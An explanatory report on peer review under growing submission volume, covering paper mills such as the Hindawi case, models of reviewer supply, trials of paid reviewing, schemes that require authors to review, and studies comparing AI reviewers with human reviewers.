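These reviews had no detectable effect on which papers the journal rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored the reviews and relied on their own judgment or on the other reviewers, which again gives editors more work.

In Silverchair's survey, 53 percent of reviewers said they used AI for part of the work. Nobody has shown that reviewers use it because they have too much to read, and some may simply find it convenient. But if overloaded reviewers do hand part of the reading to AI, their reports will still arrive on time and at the usual length, so publishers' figures on delays and completed reviews will look normal.

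## What paper mills show about review under heavy volume

Paper mills were selling fabricated papers in bulk years before AI systems could write a convincing one, so their history is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what happens to peer review when submissions increase sharply. The experiment is confounded, because mills also worked with editors and with reviewers who promptly returned meaningless reports. Journals facing a surge of AI-written papers need to know how much of the damage came from volume and how much from those insiders.

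### How a mill makes its money

A mill's customers are researchers who need publications for a degree, a job or a promotion. To serve them quickly, mills probably write from templates and change only the technical terms, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. A paper about one gene in lung cancer can then become a paper about another gene in liver cancer. Mills also invent data, reuse images and sell places on the author list to people who have never worked together. The same study cites estimates of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years and earnings of tens of millions of dollars a year.

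Customers pay for a published paper, so the mill has to get it accepted. It can pick journals with weak checks, but having someone inside the journal is more reliable. Many journals publish special issues, collections on one theme that unpaid "guest editors" usually run. Researchers can propose these issues themselves. Social Science Space describes a tip-off from April 2022 about a scheme that allegedly exploited this process and took bulk orders through a website.

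Some businesses act as brokers between authors and journals. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), by Richardson, Hong and colleagues, describes one called ARDA, which advertises guaranteed publication in a list of journals. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, a journal about HIV/AIDS care, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Many employers credit only papers in journals that a major index covers, so a journal loses its value to ARDA's customers when an index drops it. After Scopus, Elsevier's index, dropped a group of the listed journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them and added others.

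### How Richardson and colleagues found suspect papers and editors

Reese Richardson, who doubted that arXiv could enforce its ban, led that study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. His group used 47,387 retraction records from Retraction Watch's database and data on 105,325 articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a site where readers post concerns about published papers. They also merged specialists' lists of likely mill papers into one collection of 32,786. Specialists find such papers mainly by looking for things that separate papers shouldn't share, such as an image.

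The researchers looked for suspect editors at PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702, or about one in 400. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have 0.25 retractions on average, so ten would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The researchers tested all 18,329 editors this way, allowing for differences between years and for the few editors who would look suspicious by chance in so large a group.

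The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments, with some on both lists. Adding editors whose own papers went to flagged colleagues unusually often brought the total to 45. They made up 0.25 percent of the editors and accepted 1.3 percent of the papers, but they accepted 30 percent of the papers that PLOS ONE later retracted. By these figures, PLOS ONE retracted about 6 percent of the papers they accepted and less than 0.2 percent of those accepted by other editors. One group, active from 2020 to 2023, mostly handled one another's submissions, which Richardson described to The New York Times (2025) as collusion.

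The true concentration may be less extreme. PLOS ONE retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, in nearly identical notices, so it presumably investigated the group as a whole. Equally bad papers handled by other editors may not have been examined as closely.

The researchers also linked 2,213 papers that shared images and found that the linked papers tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publisher. A mill that sends a batch of papers to a journal where it has help would leave this pattern. Journals had retracted only 34 percent of these papers, although when two unrelated studies share an image, at least one of them did not happen as described.

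Mills also favor certain topics. In six neighboring areas of RNA biology, journals corrected papers at similar rates, between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. But they retracted about 0.1 percent of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR and, at the peak, about 4 percent of those on microRNAs and cancer. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain so large a difference between such similar fields.

The number of suspected mill papers published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all papers every 15. Over six years, those rates would produce 16 times as many suspected mill papers a year, about 3.5 times as many retractions and a third more papers overall. The researchers projected the trends from 2020, so the rates mostly describe the time before ChatGPT.

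The 1.5-year figure is the least certain of the three. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may have searched harder over time, which would make an old problem appear to be growing quickly. Experts believe they have missed the vast majority of mill papers, so the true number is probably much higher than the number detected, whatever its growth rate.

### Hindawi, from 2020 to 2024

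Hindawi published open-access journals and charged authors for each accepted paper. Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, bought it in January 2021 for about $300 million. Heathers, who is scathing about both companies, writes in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that by then guest editors at several Hindawi journals were accepting nonsensical papers in bulk. One Hindawi journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, had been publishing about 200 papers a year. It had published 2,429, largely through special issues, in the part of 2022 before Times Higher Education ran *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*.

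The warning signs were public. Heathers describes two analyses that outside researchers did using only the dates and email addresses printed on the papers. One found that papers in a 2022 issue took about 20 days on average to go from submission to revised version, hardly enough time to find reviewers. The other found that 51 of 62 contact authors in a special issue used email addresses from a university where they didn't work. Readers had also left more than 2,000 comments about Hindawi papers on PubPeer before August 2022, but neither company routinely monitored the site.

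Hindawi began to investigate in April 2022, after a journal's chief editor complained about one special issue. In Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022), a company executive said that staff compared reviewers across journals and found duplicated text in some reports, a few people who had written a great many reports, and some reports that had arrived extremely quickly. In September 2022, Hindawi decided to retract 511 papers based on reviewer activity alone.

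The investigation began with one editor's complaint, 15 months after Wiley bought Hindawi and after thousands of papers had come out. Heathers counts 20 months by measuring to August 2022, when the two companies formed a joint investigation team.

The scale of the problem became clear slowly. In April 2023, Wiley expected to retract about 1,200 more papers, according to a statement reproduced by UKSG (2023). By December it had retracted more than 8,000 (Retraction Watch, *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles*, 2023). Heathers later put the total at about 11,300 and could still find unretracted nonsense papers. In March 2023, Clarivate dropped 19 Hindawi journals from its main index, Web of Science. Those journals had published half of Hindawi's articles in 2022, according to George Washington University's library. Wiley estimated that the affair cost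 it $35 to 40 million in revenue in one financial year, and announced that it would stop using the Hindawi name in 2024.

### What AI adds

Mills used to disguise copied text with software that swapped in synonyms, often badly. Heathers found surviving Hindawi papers by searching for the word "bosom", because such software turns "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". AI systems rewrite text without leaving traces like these, and mills can use public datasets instead of inventing data.

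The clearest example involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines a sample of Americans and makes the results public. A formulaic NHANES paper reports whether one possible cause, such as a diet score, is associated with one disease. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) object that most diseases have several causes and that these papers don't correct for false discoveries.

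That correction matters because there are so many pairs to test. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on 217 possible causes and 162 outcomes, which make 35,154 pairs. If none of them were linked, testing each pair once at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 1,760 "significant" results.

Maupin and colleagues found 3,465 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 on the pairs of causes and outcomes in their list. About 12 percent of them, 411 papers, effectively repeated another paper, with the same cause and outcome and at most a small change in the years or ages covered. Six papers on whether a diet and lifestyle score is related to kidney disease appeared within one year. The 411 papers cover 156 pairs, so if one paper on each pair counts as the original, 255 are repeats.

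The number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. If authors had picked topics at random, that doubling would have produced at most about four times as many repeats, so chance doesn't explain the rise. Maupin and colleagues probably go too far when they say the only plausible explanation is that authors bought papers from the same hidden sources. A fashion for a few new health scores could also lead honest teams to the same idea, and the researchers had deliberately searched for topics with a history of mill activity. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the papers alone whether a mill or a newcomer with a chatbot wrote them.

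They also tested how easily AI could produce more. Using widely available chatbots, they made three new manuscripts from published NHANES papers in about two hours each, or perhaps four if that excludes the manual checking they mention separately. They then ran the manuscripts through iThenticate, a plagiarism detector that many publishers use. The overall similarity scores were 26, 19 and 14 percent, and no single source accounted for more than 5 percent, the usual level for concern.

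Three manuscripts are a small sample, and the researchers don't claim that theirs would get past a careful editor or reviewer. But the result isn't surprising, because such programs compare only wording.

Repetition also distorts what readers believe. An analysis of NHANES data by Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link. Those three papers had about 30 citations in total, compared with two for the careful analysis.

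### Volume or insiders

One reading of this history is that review failed because there was too much to check. Singer's *Confronting the inevitable* (2025), a reply to Richardson's study, argues that fraudulent papers take less work to produce than to review. The blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) compares the surge of AI-written papers to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests that take less effort to send than to answer. If a manuscript takes two hours to make and gets two five-hour reviews, reviewing it takes five times as much labor as making it.

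Heavy volume doesn't explain Hindawi's case well. Special issues bring their own guest editors, who find their own reviewers, so the number of people handling papers grew along with submissions. The problem was who those people were, since a broker can guarantee acceptance only if it has some control over the decision, and volume alone wouldn't give it that. Publishers that charge authors on acceptance earn nothing from a rejected paper, and Wiley's lost revenue gives some idea of what those acceptances had been worth.

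Special issues at other publishers may carry the same risk. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* examined retracted papers about AI and found that 82 percent had appeared in special issues, though nearly half of the retractions came in 2023 and many were probably Hindawi's.

At PLOS ONE, flagged editors accepted 30 percent of the retracted papers, far more than their share, but editors the test did not flag accepted the other 70 percent. Some of those papers were retracted for honest errors, and others probably involved corrupt editors who handled too few papers for the test to catch. Even so, corrupt editors can't be the whole explanation.

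The NHANES papers look more like a failure of ordinary review. They appeared in 112 journals, and Maupin and colleagues present no evidence that editors colluded. Many authors submitted nearly identical studies at about the same time, when no reviewer could have known about the others, so more hours of reviewing would not have helped much. Journals have less excuse for the 67 times they published a repeat of a study they had already printed, because a search of their own archives would have found the earlier one.

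High volume also makes it easier for paper mills to place their own people as editors. A journal that grows tenfold in a couple of years has to recruit editors faster than it can vet them, and mills are willing to supply them. Journals and conferences that are now expanding their committees to cope with AI-written submissions therefore have reason to be cautious.

### Remedies for each problem

Limits and faster screening make sense if volume is the problem. Byrne and Stender (*More science friction for less science fiction*, 2025) want journals, reviewers and readers to recognize formulaic papers more readily. Some journals now automatically reject simple studies of public health datasets, though Maupin and colleagues cite reports that this may have diverted such papers to other journals. Caps on papers per author do little against mills, because each customer may need only one paper. A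 submission fee would deter some authors, but a mill can add it to the price.

If insiders are the problem, limits and AI reviewers won't solve it, because a corrupt editor can ignore a critical report from a human or an AI. Publishers need to check the identity of guest editors, compare reviewers' activity across journals and act on outside complaints. They could also name the editor who handled each paper, as PLOS ONE does, so that outsiders can run tests like Richardson's. Richardson and colleagues go further and want to bar anyone with a conflict of interest from detection, investigation and punishment, including journals and universities that investigate their own people.

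Charging for submission instead of acceptance would address both problems, because authors would pay for the checking and the publisher would no longer lose money by rejecting a paper. The publisher would have a reason to attract hopeless submissions, but those at least wouldn't end up in the literature.

### How much shared screening catches

A publisher working alone can't see that a paper is also under review elsewhere. STM, the main trade association of academic publishers, runs the Integrity Hub, a shared service meant to detect these duplicate submissions. The Hub was screening more than 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024), and 125,000 a month by September 2025, according to STM (2025). More than 35 publishers had built it into their editorial work and were intercepting about 1,000 submissions a month for suspected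 mill activity.

The Hub intercepted 0.8 percent of the papers it screened. A screening trial at Wiley in 2024 flagged 10 to 13 percent of about 10,000 manuscripts a month, according to Journalology's *Detecting paper mills*. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a flag starts an inquiry and an interception presumably ends one. Wiley's journals may also have attracted more mills than most. But if even 5 percent of the Hub's submissions came from mills, it would be stopping only about one in six of them. Nobody has published how many mill papers get through or how many honest papers the tools flag, which would settle the question.

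False alarms are a serious constraint. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which describes publishers' efforts favorably, acknowledges that too many false alarms create unsustainable workloads. If Wiley's rate applied to all 125,000 submissions, staff would have to look into at least 12,500 manuscripts a month.

Coverage is limited too. The Hub's rate comes to 1.5 million submissions a year, while Elsevier and Springer Nature alone received more than 7 million in 2025. Large publishers also have their own tools, and one told STM's interviewers that a new system had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Smaller publishers depend more on shared or purchased tools, and thousands of them are still outside these schemes. A mill that fails at a large publisher can then submit to one of those.

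### How fast retractions follow

Journals had retracted 28.7 percent of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace, and the researchers expect the final share to be only about 25 percent. Specialists' lists contain mistakes, so some of the remaining papers may be legitimate, but probably not most.

Journals take a long time to retract papers. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months, and nearly a third of retractions took more than three years. The delay has barely changed since 2000, despite new software. The median was about 22 months for papers on microRNAs as signs of disease (*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*) and about 26 months for research on brain and spinal tumors (*Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*). These figures leave out papers that journals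 have yet to retract, so the full delay is longer.

Investigations are slow partly because publishers have to gather evidence, hear from authors and universities, and stay within the law. STM's interviewees said that clear plagiarism cases can take weeks and complicated ones years. Some delays are hard to defend, though. Clarivate put *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, on hold in 2024 and dropped it in May 2025. The journal was still working through its back issues in October 2026, when it retracted 119 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

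Richardson and colleagues estimated that the yearly output of suspected mill papers doubles every 18 months, which is also how long a typical rheumatology retraction takes. Doctors and officials may rely on the papers in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with authors from one suspected mill, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Patents, policy documents and clinical guidelines frequently cited them, and retracting a paper doesn't automatically change the documents that cite it.

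## Would the supply of reviewers grow to meet demand?

Nearly every check described so far is short of expert reading time, but the supply of that time can change. If AI lets researchers finish a month's work in a week, an optimist would expect many of them to spend some of the saved time reviewing, while a pessimist would expect them to write more papers instead, and to review less as the papers they are sent get worse.

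The way scientists use the time AI saves them gives only limited support to the optimistic view that the supply of reviewers will grow. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of those who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Scientists also get more out of time spent on research than they used to, while promotion committees still give little credit for reviewing.

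A better reason for optimism is that editors share out the work unevenly. According to *Will anyone review this paper?*, a fairly small share of researchers does most of the reviewing, and invitations to researchers in non-Western countries have not kept up with how much research those countries now produce, presumably because of who sits on editorial boards. Editors could probably find more reviewers by asking different people.

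### Why cheaper papers could drive reviewers away

Achim's model is the most careful argument for pessimism. In it, authors know how good their work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope. She can offer broad papers a thorough review, which directs reviewers toward good work as long as weak authors find a broad paper too laborious to write.

The quality of the author's work is θ, the paper's scope is x and the depth of review is r. Reviewing the paper establishes knowledge worth v(x, r, θ). The author's cost of drafting it is c(x, θ; τ), which falls as τ, the state of technology, rises. The author's payoff is v − c.

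The editor designs one combination of scope and depth for weak authors, marked L, and another for strong authors, marked H. A weak author keeps to her own if

v(x_H, r_H, θ_L) − v(x_L, r_L, θ_L) ≤ c(x_H, θ_L; τ) − c(x_L, θ_L; τ)

The left side is what she would gain from the review meant for strong authors. The right side is the extra effort of drafting a paper broad enough to get that review, which shrinks toward zero as τ rises. To keep the inequality true, the editor must raise x_H, cut r_H or raise r_L. Raising x_H adds to reviewers' work, and the other two move scrutiny from strong papers to weak ones. Achim proves that keeping the left side at any fixed amount above zero, while still learning something from the strong papers, eventually takes more hours than any finite supply of reviewers can provide.

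Now let T be the hours that reviewers give and V(T, τ) the most knowledge the editor can establish with them. Reviewers give time until the cost of another hour, C′(T), matches the value they put on what an average hour achieves:

C′(T) = φ × V(T, τ) / T

Here φ is how much reviewers care about contributing. Beyond some level of technology, V at any given T stops rising and may fall. If V falls, the right side falls too, reviewers give fewer hours, and the editor can establish even less.

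### A two-author example

An invented example follows the same logic, though it simplifies the model by treating any scope beyond one unit as padding. One strong author and one weak author each write a paper. Fully checking the strong paper establishes 10 points of knowledge, fully checking the weak one establishes 2, and checking half of either establishes half as much. An author's payoff is the points established from her paper minus her drafting cost. Reviewers need five hours to fully check one unit of scope, and the total hours they offer equal 2.5 times the number of points they expect to establish per hour.

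Suppose drafting takes 2 points per unit of scope. The weak author would use 2 points to gain at most 2, so she doesn't submit. Reviewers check the strong paper in five hours and establish 10 points, or 2 an hour. At that rate they offer 2.5 × 2 = 5 hours, which is what the editor needs.

If AI halves the effort of drafting, the weak author can gain from a one-unit paper. The editor's best response is to require 1.26 units and have reviewers check 63 percent of the paper. Imitating the strong author would then gain the weak author 1.26 points but take effort worth 1.26 points, so she still does not submit. The reviewers spend about four hours and establish 6.3 points, or 1.6 an hour.

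If the cost falls to 0.25, keeping the weak author out would take too many hours, so the editor accepts a one-unit paper from each author and reviewers check 30 percent of each. They give three hours and establish 3.6 points, or 1.2 an hour. If they had still given five hours, they would have established 6 points, so the cut in their hours makes the loss considerably worse.

### When the result reverses

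The decline depends on the editor being unable to see quality. If she could, she would send out only the strong paper, and reviewers would give five hours and establish 10 points at all three drafting costs. Real editors can partly see quality, so any early sign of it that authors can't fake would help.

Faster checking also increases the number of hours people volunteer, because each hour achieves more. If software cut the time to check one unit from five hours to four, reviewers in the cheapest case would give 3.75 hours instead of three and establish 5.6 points instead of 3.6.

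A submission fee can replace the effort that used to deter weak authors. In the example, a fee worth 2 points keeps the weak author out even when drafting takes almost no effort, and the strong author still gains 7.75. Achim points out, however, that a flat fee affects only who submits. The fee has to rise with scope to separate strong from weak authors among those who still submit, but journals typically charge everyone the same.

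The model's assumptions about reviewers matter just as much. One is that reviewers care what their time achieves. A 2007 survey that Achim cites supports this, since a paper's likely contribution to its field was among the main reasons people gave for accepting an invitation. Another is that reviewers decide how much time to give before they know which papers they will get. In practice, they usually see an abstract first and can decline weak papers, which should limit the damage. Achim also assumes that AI doesn't make an hour of reviewing any less of a burden.

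Even with these assumptions, Achim proves only that past some level of technology, reviewing stops growing and may shrink. The proof doesn't identify that level, and the decline can end once the editor treats everyone alike. Society could still be better off, because researchers spend less on producing papers.

### Overload, noise and more submissions

Reviewing can also get worse simply because there are more papers to review. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, the published version of *Will anyone review this paper?*, model authors deciding whether to submit to a leading journal. An author submits if her chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of publishing there, exceeds the cost of submitting. If publishing there is worth five times that cost, her chance of acceptance must be above 20 percent.

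Suppose a mediocre paper would have a 10 percent chance of acceptance with careful reviewers, so its author sends it elsewhere. If reviewers are rushed and make more mistakes, the chance might rise to 25 percent, and she submits it. As more authors do the same, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less suitable people. Reviews become less reliable, and more mediocre papers become worth submitting.

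Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this loop would run until everyone submits everything. But the loop makes the effects of a temporary surge last longer, because noisy reviews keep attracting extra papers after the surge has passed. They suggest this is one reason the change in reviewers' behavior after the COVID-19 pandemic has persisted.

Desk rejection could slow the loop, and in Bergstrom and Gross's model it benefits authors, readers and reviewers when there is only one leading journal. When journals share reviewers, however, each gets the full benefit of a review, while the reviewer's fatigue affects them all. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to desk-reject too few papers.

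A cap on submissions would interrupt this loop, but it would do less about the problem Achim describes, which arises even when the number of authors is fixed. Neither model has been fitted to data closely enough to predict how many reviewers a journal will lose.

### Can volunteers end the crisis?

Authors could also volunteer to reduce the load. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) imagine a journal that invites authors to enter a lottery in which it rejects some papers at random before review. Authors who enter give up a small chance of publication so that reviewers have more time for the remaining papers.

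Authors in this model care about their own publications and about the quality of the literature. Those with weak papers enter because they have little to lose, and those with strong papers don't. Voluntary entry achieves almost none of the possible improvement when authors put 90 percent of the weight on their own publications, and more than 80 percent of it when that weight is 10 percent.

The size of that improvement depends on how quickly reviews get better as the load falls. Tang and colleagues write the noise in reviews as

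noise = baseline × (share of papers reviewed)^β

and mostly use β = 8. If the lottery removed a tenth of the papers, noise would then fall to 0.9⁸, or 43 percent of its previous level. It is hard to believe that reading nine papers instead of ten would make a reviewer more than twice as accurate. With β = 1, noise would fall by only 10 percent. Tang and colleagues do find noise rising with submissions at ICLR, but they acknowledge that the data are too limited for precise calibration.

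Authors in the model also know how good their papers are. In the conference survey that Lawford cites, the median author put the chance of acceptance at almost three times the real rate, so many authors with weak papers would probably think they had too much to lose by volunteering. Customers of paper mills have even less reason to volunteer.

### Paying reviewers

Journals that rely on volunteers can't raise wages when they are short of reviewers, the way employers can. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a test of paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*. In alternate two-week blocks from September 2023 to March 2024, every invitation to review a research report included an offer of $250 for completing the review.

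*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) describes a journal that sent 715 invitations to review 131 manuscripts, some with an offer of payment. Reviewers accepted 53 percent of the paid invitations and 48 percent of the unpaid ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed reviews for 50 percent of the paid invitations and 42 percent of the unpaid ones, a difference slightly less likely to be due to chance. Paid reviews arrived in a median of 11 days and unpaid reviews in 12. Editors' median quality score was 75 out of 100 for both groups, but they graded only 205 of the 333 reviews.

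The journal would pay about $150,000 a year at this rate, mostly to people who would have reviewed for nothing. For every 100 invitations with an offer, it paid $12,400 for about 50 reviews, between seven and eight more than it would have received without paying. Each additional review cost about $1,600.

*Biology Open*, a journal published by the nonprofit Company of Biologists, had far more striking results. It signed up paid reviewers in advance instead of offering money to whomever an editor invited. The publisher asks reviewers to have a PhD and extensive research experience, to answer each invitation within one business day and to submit a report within four more. Reviewers who are late or do poor work don't get paid.

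*Biology Open* first tried paid review with two of its ten editors in the second half of 2024, paying some reviewers per paper and others a retainer, according to *Fast & Fair peer review*. *Biology Open 2024* reports that all 20 manuscripts got a decision within seven business days, averaging 4.6. In *Biology Open 2025*, the journal's editor, Gorelick (2026), writes that paid review became the default in 2025, at £220 per manuscript.

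Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that in 2025 paid reviewers accepted 67 percent of invitations and completed 98 percent of the reviews they accepted, compared with 23 and 87 percent under conventional review. At those rates, 100 invitations produce about 66 paid reviews or 20 unpaid ones. The average wait for a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. Editors gave low scores to fewer paid reviews than unpaid ones, and the journal accepted about 60 percent of papers under both models.

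This comparison is much weaker than the one at *Critical Care Medicine*, because nobody assigned papers at random. Papers went through conventional review when no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, or when a sister journal had rejected and transferred them. Reviewers were presumably harder to find for some of these papers. The contracted reviewers had also already agreed to review quickly, so they accepted invitations more often.

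Still, a drop from seven weeks to one is too large for these differences to explain easily. The contract probably matters more than the money, since £220 is not much more than the $250 that barely changed review speed at *Critical Care Medicine*. In an earlier experiment that Cotton and colleagues cite, a $100 gift card cut the median review time at an economics journal by eight days, so even small payments can speed up reviewing where it is slow.

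Neither trial can show whether payment increases the total amount of reviewing, because a biologist who reviews for *Biology Open* may then turn down an unpaid request from another journal. If every journal paid, none would gain reviewers by being one of the few that did, and total reviewing would increase only if people were willing to spend more hours on it.

Payment can also reduce goodwill, because people who review out of duty may decide that their time is worth more than the fee. *Will anyone review this paper?* warns that journals probably couldn't go back to relying on volunteers once they started paying. Paying per report also rewards speed over care unless an editor checks the report, as *Biology Open*'s editors do. These checks matter more now that some businesses pay researchers to review for journals. LaLIST's *Rémunéré à l’examen par les pairs* (2026) describes a study that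 found thousands of such offers. After Hindawi, editors have reason to ask who is paying a reviewer and why.

### What it would cost to pay for every review

Hahnel forecasts that tenfold growth would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, which implies that journals now need 20 to 30 million. At $250 each, those reviews would cost $5 to 7.5 billion a year. As a check, FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge*, a campaign page, cites an estimate that US researchers donated $1.5 billion worth of reviewing time in 2020. If they did a quarter of the world's reviewing, which is only a guess, the worldwide total would be $6 billion.

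A journal that sends half of its submissions to two reviewers each and accepts a quarter of all submissions needs four reviews for every paper it publishes. Paying $250 per review would add $1,000 to the cost of each published paper. Many publishers that charge authors thousands of dollars could afford this, but nonprofit journals that charge nothing would need a new source of money.

Running a system to pay reviewers adds to the cost of the payments. The *Biology Open* pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000, of which reviewers received £16,820, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025). The total was £2,500 to £3,000 per manuscript, though much of it went on contracts and software that the journal wouldn't need to buy again.

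It is uncertain how many more reviews publishers would get for $5 billion or more. At *Critical Care Medicine*, invitations that offered payment produced 18 percent more reviews than those that didn't. If payment had the same effect everywhere, reviews would increase by a slightly smaller percentage than Elsevier's submissions did in 2025 alone. Contracts like *Biology Open*'s might do better, but only if they bring in people who weren't already reviewing elsewhere.

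### Requiring authors to review

Conferences can also make reviewing a condition of submitting. ACL, a major conference on language technology, requires authors to review papers, and Parra and colleagues want software engineering conferences to do the same. The number of reviewers then rises automatically with the number of submissions.

If each paper has four authors and needs three reviews, each author has to write less than one review per paper. So there are enough reviewers if authors are able and willing to review well. Many aren't able to yet. Parra and colleagues would require authors to take an online course first, but they offer no evidence on how ACL's rule has affected the quality of its reviews.

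People who are required to review can now use AI to do it with very little effort. Parra and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR's 2026 conference that found more than 15,000 reviews written entirely by AI. A conference that required every author to review would also recruit paper mills' customers as reviewers, unless it checked who its authors were.

One way to enlarge the pool is to train newcomers alongside experienced reviewers. At MSR, a software engineering conference, two regular committee members and one junior member review each paper, so regular members do a third less reviewing than if they filled all three places. Parra and colleagues report that this approach has enlarged the pool, but few conferences use it and most programs last only one cycle.

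Authors could also do an easier job than a full review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates a system in which authors read short summaries of other submissions, about ten an hour, to help decide which papers get a full review. This first stage removes a fifth of submissions. If its judgments were as reliable as one full review, which is a poor guide to quality in the simulation, it would remove only 0.3 percent of the very best papers. But nobody has measured how much accuracy readers lose by seeing only a summary, and the simulation leaves out authors who try to manipulate the process.

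*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) proposes that researchers earn credits for good reviews and use them to submit papers, which would let them review when they have time and submit later. Submitting takes more credits when papers outnumber the reviews available and fewer when reviewers have time to spare. Newcomers start with some credits, and credits expire so that people can't hoard them. The obvious way to cheat is for friends to praise one another's reviews, which Farooq and Iqbal would look for with network analysis and random audits. They propose testing the idea in simulations and then in a randomized trial at a workshop before any large conference adopts it.

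## How well do AI reviewers find errors?

Paying reviewers or requiring authors to review can add only a limited number of hours of human reading. An AI review would save far more time if it could safely replace a human one. Human reviewers also miss many errors, so the fair comparison is between an AI reviewer and the person it would replace.

### What human reviewers miss

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about 10 percent of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021). If each committee had accepted a random quarter of its papers, the figure would have been about 75 percent. The committees therefore did better than chance,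 but luck still decided many acceptances. Both experiments predate the recent surge in submissions.

Two reviewers can see the same flaw and weigh it differently, so disagreement doesn't prove that either committee missed an error. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers, who found three or fewer of the nine on average.

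Reviewers also raise objections that don't hold up. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected 23,215 criticisms of papers submitted to ICLR, 62 percent from human reviewers and the rest from an AI model, and had another AI model grade each one. Only 27 percent rested on correct premises and raised a real doubt about one of the paper's main claims, while 45 percent rested on premises that were wrong or uncertain. These figures combine human and AI criticisms, so they don't show which were worse. Three experts who graded a sample agreed only moderately, so what counts as a good criticism is somewhat uncertain.

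### Comparing reviews one criticism at a time

In May 2026 Kim and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of human and AI reviews so far. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, for which both the human reviews and an early version of the manuscript were public. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the early versions. They could open the supplementary files and source code and search the web, but not the publisher's sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

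Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms in their own fields. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it had any, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for the criticism. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
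|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the models, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance, though the other two models' leads could be.

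These percentages probably overstate how well the AI models did, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms while people could write as many as they liked. A reviewer with such a limit can leave out doubtful points, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap for the AI. By their counts, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. Significance is also the least reliable of the three judgments. When a second scientist rated the same criticism, the two agreed about its correctness 86 percent of the time but about its significance only 60 percent.

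In written comments, the scientists explained many of the AI mistakes. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that a model didn't know a field's norms. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. An expert replied that CERN, the laboratory involved, keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. Another 37 comments were about models calling something missing when it was in the paper. Claude objected that an air pollution study ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

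The scientists also praised the models for work that people tend to skip, such as checking statistical assumptions and comparing the source code with the text. One expert admitted to not reading code regularly because it would take too long.

### Why a panel of AI reviewers adds less than it seems

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. A single AI model made 27.1 percent of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as a second human reviewer (25.8 percent). But when the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, 21.0 percent of the pairs from two AI models matched, compared with 3.1 percent of the pairs from two people.

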